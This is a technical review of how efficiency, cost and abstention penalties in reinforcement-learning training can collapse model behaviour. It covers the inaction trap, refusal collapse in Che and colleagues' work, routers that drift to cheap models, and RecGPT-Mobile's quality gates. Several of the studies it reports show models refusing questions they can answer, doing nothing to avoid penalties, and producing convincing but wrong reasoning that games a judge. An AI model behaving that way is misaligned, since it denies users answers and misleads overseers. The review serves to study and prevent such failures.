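In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call a related failure the *inaction trap*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks each step of a proof. Under one reward, the model lost points for every step that produced an error and earned nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, since it could avoid errors by attempting nothing.

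When a credit for progress was added, two of three runs still collapsed, but the third reached full success. The model kept proving theorems in every run with three other rewards, none of which included a penalty. The most consistent of these rewards gave credit for progress only if the proof eventually succeeded.

A penalty on resource use should push a system towards inaction at least as strongly as a penalty on bad steps, because it applies to every step. Rewarding success as well doesn't remove this danger on hard tasks. If every attempt in a group fails, all get the same score for success, and only the penalty separates them. GRPO then reinforces the attempts with the smallest penalties, which may be the ones that did least. An additive token penalty has this effect on any question the model can't yet solve. A hard gate avoids this by giving every failure zero reward, so the group produces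 no update.

The same problem appeared in a simulated airline's customer service. Li and Shi penalised breaches of general rules, such as acting without confirming first, that had little to do with whether the customer got the right outcome. The model learned to avoid breaches by making no risky calls at all, and it collapsed within a few rounds of training.

However, penalties do not always make a model passive. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Li and Shi combined a reward for success with a penalty for destructive commands and a credit for compliant actions. Compared with rewarding success alone, this reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run and raised productive actions from about 4 to about 13. The small model they used rarely solved these tasks under either reward (9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without), so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would lower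 a more capable model's success rate.

### Declining to answer

Some rewards let a model refuse a question. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses x, which is meant to discourage guessing. If the model is right with probability q, its expected reward for answering is

$$q - x(1-q)$$

This is positive when q is greater than x/(1 + x). At x = 4, the model should answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

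Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show that training can instead lead a model to refuse nearly everything, including questions it can answer. The collapse happens in four steps:

1. Over the training questions as a whole, wrong answers lose more reward than right answers earn. The updates make answering less likely.
2. The tendency to answer depends partly on parameters that all questions share. Losses on hard questions therefore also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.
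3. As the probability of answering, p, approaches zero, the effect of the reward on it shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.008 when p is 0.008. Easy questions could pull the model back, but it now answers them too rarely to earn the reward.
4. The usual safeguard, the penalty for drift from the reference copy, weakens too, because its pull on p contains the same factor.

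This collapse happens only because the model shares parameters across questions. Che and colleagues prove that a model with an independent setting for each question would not collapse in this way.

The researchers tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with general-knowledge questions. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. The first token of each response had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. On 500 test questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

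In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering just as quickly and started again after roughly 6,000 steps. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still refused many questions.

GRPO can also change the penalty the designer chose. As in the earlier example, a lone wrong answer among 63 refusals has an advantage of −7.9, whether the penalty x is 1 or 9, and a lone correct answer has an advantage of +7.9. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the designer set the threshold at 80%.

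Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with separate rewards for correctness and for accurate confidence. After training, the developer suppresses low-confidence answers. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions above the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

Other projects have rewarded refusal without such a collapse. Che and colleagues note that two of them used x = 1 and suggest that those projects' training data may have made answering worthwhile on average, in which case the first step of the collapse never happens. The same condition matters when a system is penalized for cost. If the penalty for a typical attempt exceeds its expected reward, a model that can refuse with little penalty has a reason to do so.

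### Calling only cheaper models

A router, which picks a model for each request, can save money by sending everything to a weak one. Three routers trained by reinforcement learning treat that saving differently:

| Router | What the reward discourages | Can a wrong answer earn reward for efficiency? |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1 | Expensive models and long outputs from them | Yes, if its format is valid |
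| xRouter | The total price of all calls | No |
| ReCal | Unnecessary calls, whatever their price | No, if its score is below a threshold |

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that can consult six larger models. For responses in a valid format, the reward is

$$R = (1-s)\,Q + s\,(1-C)$$

where s is the share of the reward that depends on cost, and C runs from 0 to 1. This is an additive reward in another form, with a weight on cost of λ = s/(1 − s). When s is above 0.5, a wrong answer at the lowest cost earns more than a correct answer at the highest. At s = 0.6, they earn 0.6 and 0.4.

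The results for five values of s, averaged over four question sets, are:

| s | Equivalent λ | Accuracy | Average cost (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 22.9% | 5.7 |

Up to s = 0.6, the router cut cost by 14% with almost no loss of accuracy. Between 0.6 and 0.7, cost fell by 77% and accuracy by almost 12 points. At 0.7 the router was worse than the same base model without training, which scored 29.3% at an average cost of 19.5 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to choose a model for each question. Their main results, in which Router-R1 beats the other routers, come from training with s = 0.

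The cost scale may have made the drop sharper. Router-R1 measures each cost against the previous 1,000, so as spending falls, the same price difference counts for more. Zhang and colleagues report that training with a cost term taught the router to try small models first and call larger ones when necessary. But at s = 0.9, average cost was between 5.3 and 6.5 on all four question sets, which suggests the router had nearly stopped using the larger models.

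xRouter's policy did not drift to one model. Qian and colleagues found that on some tasks it spread its calls over as many as seven. Untrained Qwen models in the same role were much more concentrated, sending more than 75% of the requests they delegated to GPT-5. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, xRouter scored 83% at its middle weight on cost. GPT-5 in the router's role scored 84% at about nine times the cost.

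The gate in the router's reward probably helped. Qian and colleagues also trained it on requests of varied difficulty and kept changing the available models and their prices, so it could not just learn to prefer one model. Because they did not test these measures separately, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Even with the gate, accuracy fell when the weight on cost was high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, xRouter scored 72% at the middle weight and 61% at the highest, where it spent 71% less. On AIME 2025 it fell from 77% to 50%, although that contest has only 30 questions. These results fit the fact that a gate still lets a system accept a lower success rate in exchange for lower cost.

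Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, try to directly prevent the router from collapsing onto one model. Their reward includes a bonus for calling models that the router has used less often, which applies only if the answer scores well enough. Without the bonus, training became unstable and the reward fell. When they also removed the reward term based on the number of calls, both calls and reward dropped sharply late in training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the bonus is crucial for preventing collapse. But their curves show the total number of calls rather than each model's share, so they don't establish that the router drifted to a single model. The reward also didn't include prices, so it didn't directly favor cheap models.

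Routers can also choose the most expensive model too often. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes research in which several routers did this as their budgets grew, even when a cheaper model would have been good enough. One remedy is to reward variety early in training. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the router spreads its choices, so that it tries the other models before settling on one.

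### Why early training can look like success

The reward can rise throughout a collapse in quality. If training at λ = 5 moves a model through the previous section's four behaviours, from thorough to sound to hasty to empty, its reward rises from −3.05 to −1.15 to 0.05 to 0.10.

The move from thorough to sound halves the cost and lowers quality by 0.10. It accounts for 60% of the total gain in reward, and a developer could reasonably welcome it. The move from hasty to empty adds 0.05 to the reward but lowers quality by 0.45. The reward curve therefore levels off just as the output becomes useless, as it would if the model had finished learning.

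Refusal produces a similar curve. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and a wrong answer loses 4. Its average reward is

- −1.125 if it answers everything;
- 0 if it refuses everything;
- 0.375 if it answers only the questions it knows.

As the model falls silent, its reward rises from −1.125 towards 0. A developer who didn't know that a reward of 0.375 was possible would see steady improvement. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward approaches zero from below.

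### Measurements that reveal the failure

Plotting quality and cost separately reveals the simplest cases, where both fall. In the ungated search agent, tool calls and accuracy fell together, which a single combined score could have hidden. Comparing the result with a low-cost baseline also helps, as the untrained version of Router-R1 shows.

Developers can also count the outputs in which the model did nothing: empty answers, refusals, and runs without a tool call. An average can hide these. An agent that makes 20 calls on half its tasks and none on the other half has the same average as one that makes 10 calls on every task.

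When a model refuses to answer, forcing it to answer shows whether it has lost the ability or only stopped using it. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, accuracy on forced answers stayed above 90% while the probability of answering fell almost to zero, so a test that always forced an answer would have missed the problem.

Quality on hard inputs needs to be checked separately, especially on inputs that need the resource being penalised. Without its gate, the search agent kept 57% of its gated accuracy on XBench-DeepSearch, where the gated version averaged 11 calls per question, but only 2% on BrowseComp, where the gated version averaged 47. Low accuracy alone is a poorer guide to where quality will drop. Humanity's Last Exam was the hardest of the four benchmarks for the gated agent, but the ungated one kept 45% of its accuracy there, presumably because some of those questions need reasoning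 more than searching.

For routers, two error rates are more informative than a combined score. *Under-escalation* means using a cheap option when a more expensive one was needed, and *over-escalation* means paying for more than was needed. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) measured both for systems that decide how much collaboration between models a problem needs:

| Router | Problems solved | Average tokens | Under-escalation | Over-escalation |
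|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rule | 65.0% | 28,900 | 27.4% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 73.8% | 71,300 | 18.0% | 33.3% |

The second router solves more problems, partly because it spends more, including on problems that didn't need it. A score that subtracts cost from accuracy could rate the two routers equally even though their users experienced quite different failures.

### Telling gaming from harmless shortening

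When SlimSearcher's reward included its gate, another search agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, made fewer tool calls and became more accurate. On GAIA, its tool calls fell from 20.56 to 10.61 per question and its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. On BrowseComp, its calls fell by a quarter and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.7%.

A stricter comparison is with a model trained the same way but without the efficiency terms, since training may improve quality for other reasons. Xie and colleagues made this comparison for their Qwen3 agent. The efficient version made 21% to 37% fewer calls across the four benchmarks. It scored 5.8 points higher on GAIA and 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on the other three. Differences of about a point could be noise, so most of the calls it dropped were probably unnecessary, though it may have lost a little quality.

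Whether a fall in quality counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. At s = 0.9, Router-R1 gets nine times as much reward for a wrong answer at the lowest cost as for a correct answer at the highest cost, so a designer who cared far more about cost than accuracy got roughly the behavior the formula rewards.

Training can collapse for reasons other than the reward. When Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a reward for success and no penalty, three of five runs broke down because the updates became unstable. All five runs finished when Li and Shi used a different update method. A single collapsed run with an efficiency reward is therefore weak evidence against that reward.

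Che and colleagues addressed this problem with a matched control. They repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. In all three control runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on the hard questions had caused the silence on the easy ones.

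## How does a quality floor work in one system, step by step?

The shopping app Taobao predicts what each customer will search for next, so that it can show matching products before the customer types anything. *RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that makes this prediction on the customer's phone. In a month of live tests, the model raised clicks by an average of 1.8% and payments by 2.7%. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile team at Taobao, 2026) describes a successor trained to reason before it predicts. Its reward combines a quality floor with a penalty for long reasoning, and the team compared six versions of that reward.

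The model receives a condensed record of a customer's behaviour. One customer in the report had searched for LED panel lights and floor mats for a Ford Focus, and had bought headlight bulbs. The model writes some reasoning and then exactly one search query. The efficiency measure counts only the reasoning tokens, not those in the prompt or the query. This reward trains a larger teacher model. A smaller model learns from the teacher and runs on the phone, where it writes no visible reasoning.

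Several different queries could suit the same customer, so the team could not use an answer key to mark predictions as simply right or wrong. It had to base its floor on a graded quality score instead.

### From a group of outputs to a qualified set

For each customer, the model samples a group of outputs. Each one gets a quality score from 0 to 1:

$$Q = \mathrm{clip}(w_\ell R_{\text{label}} + w_b R_{\text{behaviour}} + w_m R_{\text{model}},\ 0,\ 1)$$

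The first term measures how well the predicted query matches the one the customer typed, the second measures how well the customer's record supports it, and the third is a score from a model judge. The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B. It receives the customer's record, the real query and the predicted one, but not the length of the reasoning, so it cannot favour a prediction for having long or short reasoning.

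The judge marks seven aspects of the query, and a program combines the marks into three scores. Semantic grounding is how well the query fits the customer's behaviour, logical validity is whether it makes sense given what the customer has already bought, and expression is whether it reads like a natural search. A query with poor grounding or logic cannot qualify on expression alone. If the judge returns a malformed answer, the program rejects the whole batch instead of filling in a default score.

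A separate program then looks for hard failures:

- an empty or unreadable query;
- more than one query;
- an explanation after the query;
- an output that hits the length limit before it ends properly;
- an important detail, such as a brand, with no basis in the evidence.

Any of these earns −1, however high the quality score.

An output *qualifies* if it has no hard failure and its quality score is above a threshold, which is the system's quality floor. The team tuned this threshold to avoid false passes, because a poor output that passed could distort the length budget as well as its own reward. They fixed the threshold before evaluating any of the rewards that penalize length.

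### The budget and the charge

The program uses the qualified outputs to set a budget B, the amount of reasoning the model can use without penalty. B is a low quantile of those outputs' reasoning lengths, kept between a fixed minimum and maximum. An easy prediction tends to produce several short qualified outputs, so it gets a small budget. If the group has fewer than two qualified outputs, or if their lengths barely differ, the program applies no length penalty and scores outputs on quality alone.

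For a qualified output with L reasoning tokens, the excess cost is

$$C = \frac{\max(0,\ L - B)}{B}$$

up to a cap. An output at twice the budget has an excess cost of 1. An output below the budget has an excess cost of 0, so the model gains nothing by cutting its reasoning further. The budget can still tighten over time, because it comes from the model's own outputs. As more of the qualified outputs become short, the quantile falls too, until it reaches the fixed minimum.

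The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a hard failure} \\ \max(\tau,\ Q\,e^{-\lambda C}) & \text{if the output qualifies} \\ Q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is the minimum reward for a qualified output, which is separate from the threshold for qualifying. The gate applies the length penalty only to outputs that meet the threshold. An output that misses the threshold still receives its quality score as its reward.

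The weight λ changes during training. After each update, the program compares the qualified outputs' average excess over budget with a target and moves λ by a small multiple of the difference. If the average excess is 30%, the target is 10% and the multiple is 0.05, λ rises by 0.01. When the average is below the target, λ falls.

### One group worked through

The team does not publish its values for the threshold, τ or λ. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, τ is 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the budget is 20 tokens. A group contains a short good output, a long good output and a weak output below the threshold. The last two columns give each output's GRPO advantage, first with quality as the only reward and then with the length penalty included.

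| Output | Q | Reasoning tokens | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, good | 0.8 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| Long, good | 0.8 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −1.07 |
| Weak | 0.6 | any | 0.60 | −1.41 | −0.27 |

The long output has an excess cost of 1, so its scaled quality is 0.8 × e^(−0.5), or 0.485. The minimum reward lifts this to 0.50. (With these settings every output of this quality longer than about 39 tokens earns 0.50, so the model has no reason to prefer 40 tokens to 200.)

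The weak output now gets a higher reward than the long good one, because it receives no length penalty and the good output's penalty is larger than its advantage in quality. Training still discourages both, but it discourages the good output four times as strongly.

Raising τ to the threshold of 0.7 would stop a weak output from earning more than a qualified one. The long good output would then earn 0.70, and the weak one would still earn 0.60. But a qualified output could still earn less than another qualified output of lower quality. For example, an output with a quality of 0.95 at 40 tokens would earn 0.70, while one with a quality of 0.75 at 20 tokens would earn 0.75.

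### Protecting the ranking

RecGPT-Mobile adds a check for such reversals. When two outputs in a group clearly differ in quality, the program limits the length penalty to keep the better one ahead. If it cannot preserve that order, it drops the penalty for that group and uses quality alone. In the example, the long good output stays ahead of the weak one if λ is below 0.29. At λ = 0.25, its reward is 0.62.

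However, training can discourage a good output even when the order is kept. At λ = 0.25, the group's mean reward is 0.67, so the long good output still has a negative advantage (−0.57). Its advantage would be positive only if λ were below about 0.13.

Other length penalties have the same problem. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty changes the advantage of a correct answer from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages an answer it would otherwise have reinforced. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens with GR³, Li and colleagues' multiplicative reward. With graded quality scores, the length term reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages on average. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, it reversed only 0.3%. Graded scores are often close together within a group, so a small length penalty can move an output from one side of the mean to the other.

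These reversals appear to reduce quality. Weng and colleagues trained a version of GR³ that set every reversed advantage to zero. It kept 86.8% of the quality gained by training on quality alone, compared with 75.5% for ordinary GR³, at almost the same length. Their own method, QGLAS, prevents reversals by calculating advantages from quality first, then adding a bonus only to shorter outputs whose advantage is already positive. In the group above, QGLAS would leave the long good output's advantage at 0.71.

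### What each version of the reward produced

The team trained six versions, or arms, from the same starting model, using the same customer records and judge. Arm A0 is the starting model. The table shows the results at the end of training, which was equally long for every arm.

| Arm | Reward | Quality | Hard failures | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | None (starting model) | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
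| A1 | Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| A2 | Additive length penalty, no gate | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| A3 | Quality gate and fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| A4 | Budget set for each customer | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| A5 | Self-adjusting λ | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
| A6 | Multiplicative reward and rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

From A3 on, each arm keeps most of the previous design and adds or replaces a part. Training on quality alone raised quality by 7.7 points but lengthened the reasoning, which gave the team a reason to penalize longer reasoning.

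### The ungated penalty

Partway through training, A2's quality reached 72.8%, close to A1's best, with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens. With further training, the share of outputs containing any reasoning fell to 0.2%, and quality ended slightly below that of the starting model. A team that stopped at the earlier point might have concluded that the penalty worked.

The queries still read well. The judge's separate scores show what went wrong:

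| Arm | Semantic grounding | Logical validity | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.628 | 0.620 | 0.706 |
| A1 | 0.762 | 0.744 | 0.764 |
| A2 | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.806 |
| A3 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| A6 | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.918 |

A2 wrote more natural queries than A1, but its queries often had little to do with the customer. A judge that scored only expression would have ranked A2 above A1 and A3.

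Much of the damage also doesn't show up in the overall quality figure. A2's figure was only 0.7 points below the starting model's, while the weighted average of the three judge scores fell from 0.640 to 0.475. The overall figure probably fell less because it also counts word overlap with the real query and support in the customer's record, though the team doesn't report those parts separately.

Before A2 stopped reasoning, it spent a phase writing a single reasoning token. The team tested whether the model had compressed its reasoning into that token. Replacing it with a shuffled token changed quality by only 0.2 points, so the choice of token hardly mattered. Deleting it lowered quality by 11.1 points and raised hard failures by 15.5 points, because the model needed some token to mark the change from reasoning to answering.

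### Adding the gate and the budget

A3 penalized only outputs that met the quality floor, and only for reasoning beyond a fixed budget. Quality was 9.2 points higher than in A2, and 97.4% of outputs contained reasoning. Compared with A1, which had no length penalty, A3 used a third fewer reasoning tokens and scored 0.8 points higher.

The team concludes that the quality gate is the essential safeguard. The comparison between A2 and A3 can't establish this, because A3 introduced the gate and the one-sided budget together. The budget alone might have prevented the fall to zero tokens, since it removes any reward for going below the limit. The gate would exempt poor outputs from the penalty, so that training could focus on improving them. To separate the two effects, the team would need one arm with a budget but no gate, and another with a gate but no budget.

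### Shorter reasoning with higher quality

Replacing the fixed budget with one for each customer cut the median length from 42 tokens to 24, the largest reduction among the gated arms, and quality rose by 1.2 points. A separate experiment suggests why budgets should vary. The team put written reasoning in a model's prompt and compared the predicted query with the real one using ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1. The reasoning raised the score by 0.023 when the customer's behaviour pointed directly to one query, and by 0.087 when the behaviour suggested several competing intentions.

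In the same experiment, a short summary of the relevant behaviour helped as much as a full five-stage explanation. The score was 0.228 without reasoning, 0.315 with the summary and 0.310 with the full explanation. A model could therefore plausibly cut most of its reasoning without losing quality. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the team's example prompt gives the writer of the reasoning the correct query in advance. The team masked that query wherever it appeared, but the remaining text may still have contained hints.

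The self-adjusting λ in A5 brought a smaller gain, and both quality and length worsened slightly late in training. The team attributes this to the additive form of the penalty. A6 replaced that form with the multiplicative reward and added rank protection. It improved slowly at first, but over training its quality rose from 68.8% to 78.6% while its median length fell from 42 tokens to 14. Unlike A2, it achieved this without giving up reasoning, which 98.5% of its outputs still contained.

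A6 also combines two changes, so its 2.9-point lead over A5 could come from multiplication, rank protection or both. Each arm builds on the earlier ones, so either change might have a different effect without the per-customer budget and adjustable weight. No arm tests a soft gate on its own either. A6 scales the charge with quality, as a soft gate would, but only after an output has passed the hard threshold.

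A6 used 77% less reasoning than A1, which trained on quality alone, yet surprisingly scored 5.4 points higher. Fewer hard failures can explain only part of this gain, because even if every hard failure counted as zero quality, the remaining outputs would average 75.9% quality for A1 and 79.9% for A6. The team reports no confidence intervals, so smaller differences, such as the half point between A4 and A5, could be noise.

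### The judge in training was also the judge in testing

The same judge scored outputs during training and in the final comparison, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's preferences. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that gave marks without reasoning first. Most of the models reached the top mark from their own judge, but their marks from a stronger, independent judge eventually fell.

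As precautions against this, the RecGPT-Mobile team's procedure includes comparisons with human preferences and tests with deliberately misleading queries, but the report gives no human ratings for the six arms. In tests of the earlier phone model, Zhang and colleagues found that one version scored 0.829, 0.783 or 0.808 depending on which size of Qwen3 judged it. That 4.6-point spread is nearly as large as A6's lead over A1, but all three judges ranked the three versions they compared in the same order.

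Evaluator bias is a weaker explanation for A2's failure. A2 trained against the same evaluator as the other arms, so it had the same opportunity to learn the evaluator's preferences, yet it received the lowest quality score. A6's lead over the other gated arms is harder to trust without an independent evaluator.

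## Does a hard floor do better than a graded penalty?

Published comparisons disagree. A hard gate beat a graded penalty by 40 points on a task where a program checks outputs against strict constraints, and by two test problems out of 46 in mathematics. But when quality was a continuous score from a reward model, every threshold tested did worse than multiplicative scaling. The two experiments in which hard gates did better do not penalize resource use, so they apply to efficiency rewards only by analogy.

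### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of a hard floor and a graded penalty uses the same starting model, data, checker and training time for each run, and changes only how the reward treats poor outputs. RecGPT-Mobile's comparison of arms A2 and A3 doesn't meet this standard, because A3 adds both a gate and a fixed budget.

Researchers also have to choose how strong to make a graded penalty. A weak penalty may do worse than a hard floor, even if a stronger penalty would do as well. A fair test therefore includes several strengths and compares runs that end with the same average resource use or the same quality. Otherwise, a reward can seem to protect quality when it only penalizes resource use less.

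Results also vary by chance from one run to the next. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a standard formula for how many runs each reward needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the true difference in score, and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In Verma's experiments σ was about 5 points, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs per reward, 3 points takes about 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

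The test set also has to be large enough. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of that model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not established why they differ.

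### A hard gate on constraints

The largest difference in favour of a hard gate comes from Hero, a 14-billion-parameter code model that Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* to write programs that solve a selection problem. Each program has to choose the set of items with the highest total score, where some pairs of items add to the score and others reduce it. The set must also be the right size, include the prerequisites of every chosen item, avoid conflicting pairs and contain at most one item from each group.

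The reward gives a weight of 0.1 to the format of the response, 0.2 to working code and 0.7 to the solution's score. Massoudi and colleagues compared two versions of the last term. If s is the score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and V is the number of violated constraints, the two versions are

$$R_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } V = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } V > 0 \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = \mathrm{clip}(s - 0.15\,V,\ 0,\ 1)$$

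They kept everything else the same and trained each version with three seeds. On 1,000 test problems per seed, the hard-gated model produced a valid solution 97.83% of the time and the soft-gated model 57.40%. The hard-gated model's only failures were programs that ran out of time. The soft-gated model mostly failed by choosing items without their prerequisites.

The soft gate also had a larger average shortfall from the best known score, 43.50% against 4.09% for the hard gate. But this measure counts an invalid solution as a shortfall of 100%, and invalid solutions account for nearly all of the soft gate's figure. When the soft-gated model satisfied the constraints, its solutions were probably about as good as the hard-gated model's.

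The formula may explain why the model broke the constraints. Under the soft gate, the first violation lowers the total reward by 0.105 through the solution term and by another 0.066 through the working-code term, which gives 0.3 to a valid solution and deducts 0.03 per violation from an invalid one. The model still gets a higher total reward if breaking the constraint raises s by more than about 0.24. Each further violation raises the total reward if it adds more than about 0.16 to s.

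A larger penalty would make violations less profitable. At a penalty of 1 per violation, the soft gate would become the hard gate, since s cannot exceed 1. The experiment therefore compares two penalties on a single scale, and Massoudi and colleagues report no results for those in between. A penalty of 0.5 might have worked as well as the hard gate.

The training recipe was also fragile. Massoudi and colleagues tried several other changes, all of which kept the hard gate on the solution's score:

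| Change to the recipe | Gate | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hard | 97.8% |
| Simpler reward for working code | Hard | 74.8% |
| Different scaling of the score | Hard | 70.4% |
| Bonus for beating a greedy solver | Hard | 65.3% |
| Minimal prompt | Hard | 64.4% |
| Penalty for similar solutions | Hard | 61.3% |
| Graded penalty for violations | Soft | 57.4% |

The soft gate did worst, but every change lowered the rate by at least 23 points. The three seeds with the different scaling reached 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so two of the three hard-gated runs ended about where the soft gate did. If the soft-gated runs varied that much, establishing even a 40-point difference would take about six seeds per reward by Verma's formula.

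The change in scaling may have weakened the gate itself. The program scales each score by dividing it by an estimate of the best possible score. The alternative estimate is never lower than the original, so it can only reduce the scaled score s. When s is smaller, breaking a constraint in a valid solution reduces the reward by less, while the other reward terms stay the same size.

Another weakness of a hard gate is that it protects quality only if no other part of the reward favors the solutions it rejects. The model earned a bonus for scoring higher than a greedy solver, a simple program that picks items one at a time. Massoudi and colleagues think this bonus outweighed the gate and taught the model to risk invalid solutions in pursuit of high scores.

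Hero's task also suited a hard gate because the model could often satisfy the constraints from the start. In a separate set of runs, 86% of the groups of 64 programs contained at least one valid solution. The average number of valid solutions per group rose from 23 early in training to 51 late. Even in a group with no valid solutions, the working-code term gave a higher reward to solutions with fewer violations. The best-performing reward therefore combined a hard gate with a small graded penalty.

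### A hard gate on credit for reasoning

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared three gates on exam-style mathematics problems, whose final part usually requires a proof. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems and tested it on 46. During training, the model had access to expert solutions to the earlier parts of each problem.

A model judge marks each answer as correct or not and scores its reasoning from 1 to 5. If c is correctness and p is the reasoning score, the hard-gated reward is

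$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4 \cdot \min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on its reasoning. The soft gate lets a wrong answer earn some reward for its reasoning, and the ungated version adds weighted scores for correctness and reasoning. Tu and colleagues describe these two in words, without formulas.

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
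|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The differences in accuracy amount to two and three problems, and tuning could account for them. Tu and colleagues tried the hard gate with nine combinations of its two settings, the base reward for correctness (0.6 above) and the reasoning score that earns full credit (4 above). The table shows the best of the nine. The other eight scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, so a typical hard gate did about as well as the soft one. A fair comparison would require tuning the soft gate just as thoroughly.

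Tu and colleagues treat the last column as a rate of reward hacking, since a wrong answer with a high reasoning score may only sound convincing. The hard-gated model's rate is probably 0% because the gate gives no reward for reasoning in a wrong answer, however convincing it sounds. The model probably still wrote wrong answers with convincing reasoning. If no wrong answer had scored 3 or more, the average reasoning score could not have exceeded 3.37, even with every correct answer scoring 5, but the reported average is 3.89.

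The hard gate could still plausibly help here. The judge's instructions cap the reasoning score of a wrong answer at 3. If the ungated reward used the same weights, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a correct answer would always score higher. The gate would therefore matter most when every answer in a group is wrong.

Tu and colleagues used groups of only two answers. When two rewards differ, GRPO gives the higher one an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, however small the difference. Without the gate, a wrong proof that sounds slightly better than another wrong proof gets the same advantage as a correct proof paired with a wrong one. With the hard gate, both wrong proofs earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. In a larger group, a correct answer would usually shrink the differences in advantage between the wrong ones, so the result may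 not hold for larger groups.

Neither H²R nor Hero penalizes resource use. H²R's gate withholds credit for reasoning, and Hero's withholds credit for the solution's score. A model can earn either kind of credit and still fail at its main task, just as it can save tokens and still answer wrongly. But saving tokens is easier, because a model can immediately write less, while it has to learn how to write a convincing proof. An ungated efficiency reward could therefore do more damage than these experiments suggest, though they did not measure that.

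### Thresholds on a continuous score

Li and colleagues tested gates on an actual length penalty. They trained chat models using scores from a reward model, which they rescaled so that an answer as good as a reference answer gets 0.5. Their multiplicative reward, GR³, scales quality by a factor S:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}}, \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = Q\,S$$

where L is the answer's length and L̄ is the group's average. They converted the same factor into a penalty that switches on above a threshold τ:

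$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} Q - (1 - S) & \text{if } Q > \tau \\ Q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every threshold Li and colleagues tried led to lower quality scores than standard GRPO, which had no length penalty. The answers also became shorter than the original model's usual replies. The multiplicative reward matched standard GRPO on quality and kept length under control. They show these results as training curves, without final scores.

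They blame the sudden change at the threshold, where the length penalty applies only to answers above it. With τ at 0.7 and the penalty strength they used for mathematics, an average-length answer with a quality of 0.71 would get a reward of 0.46, while one with a quality of 0.69 would get 0.69, so the model would gain by making the better answer slightly worse.

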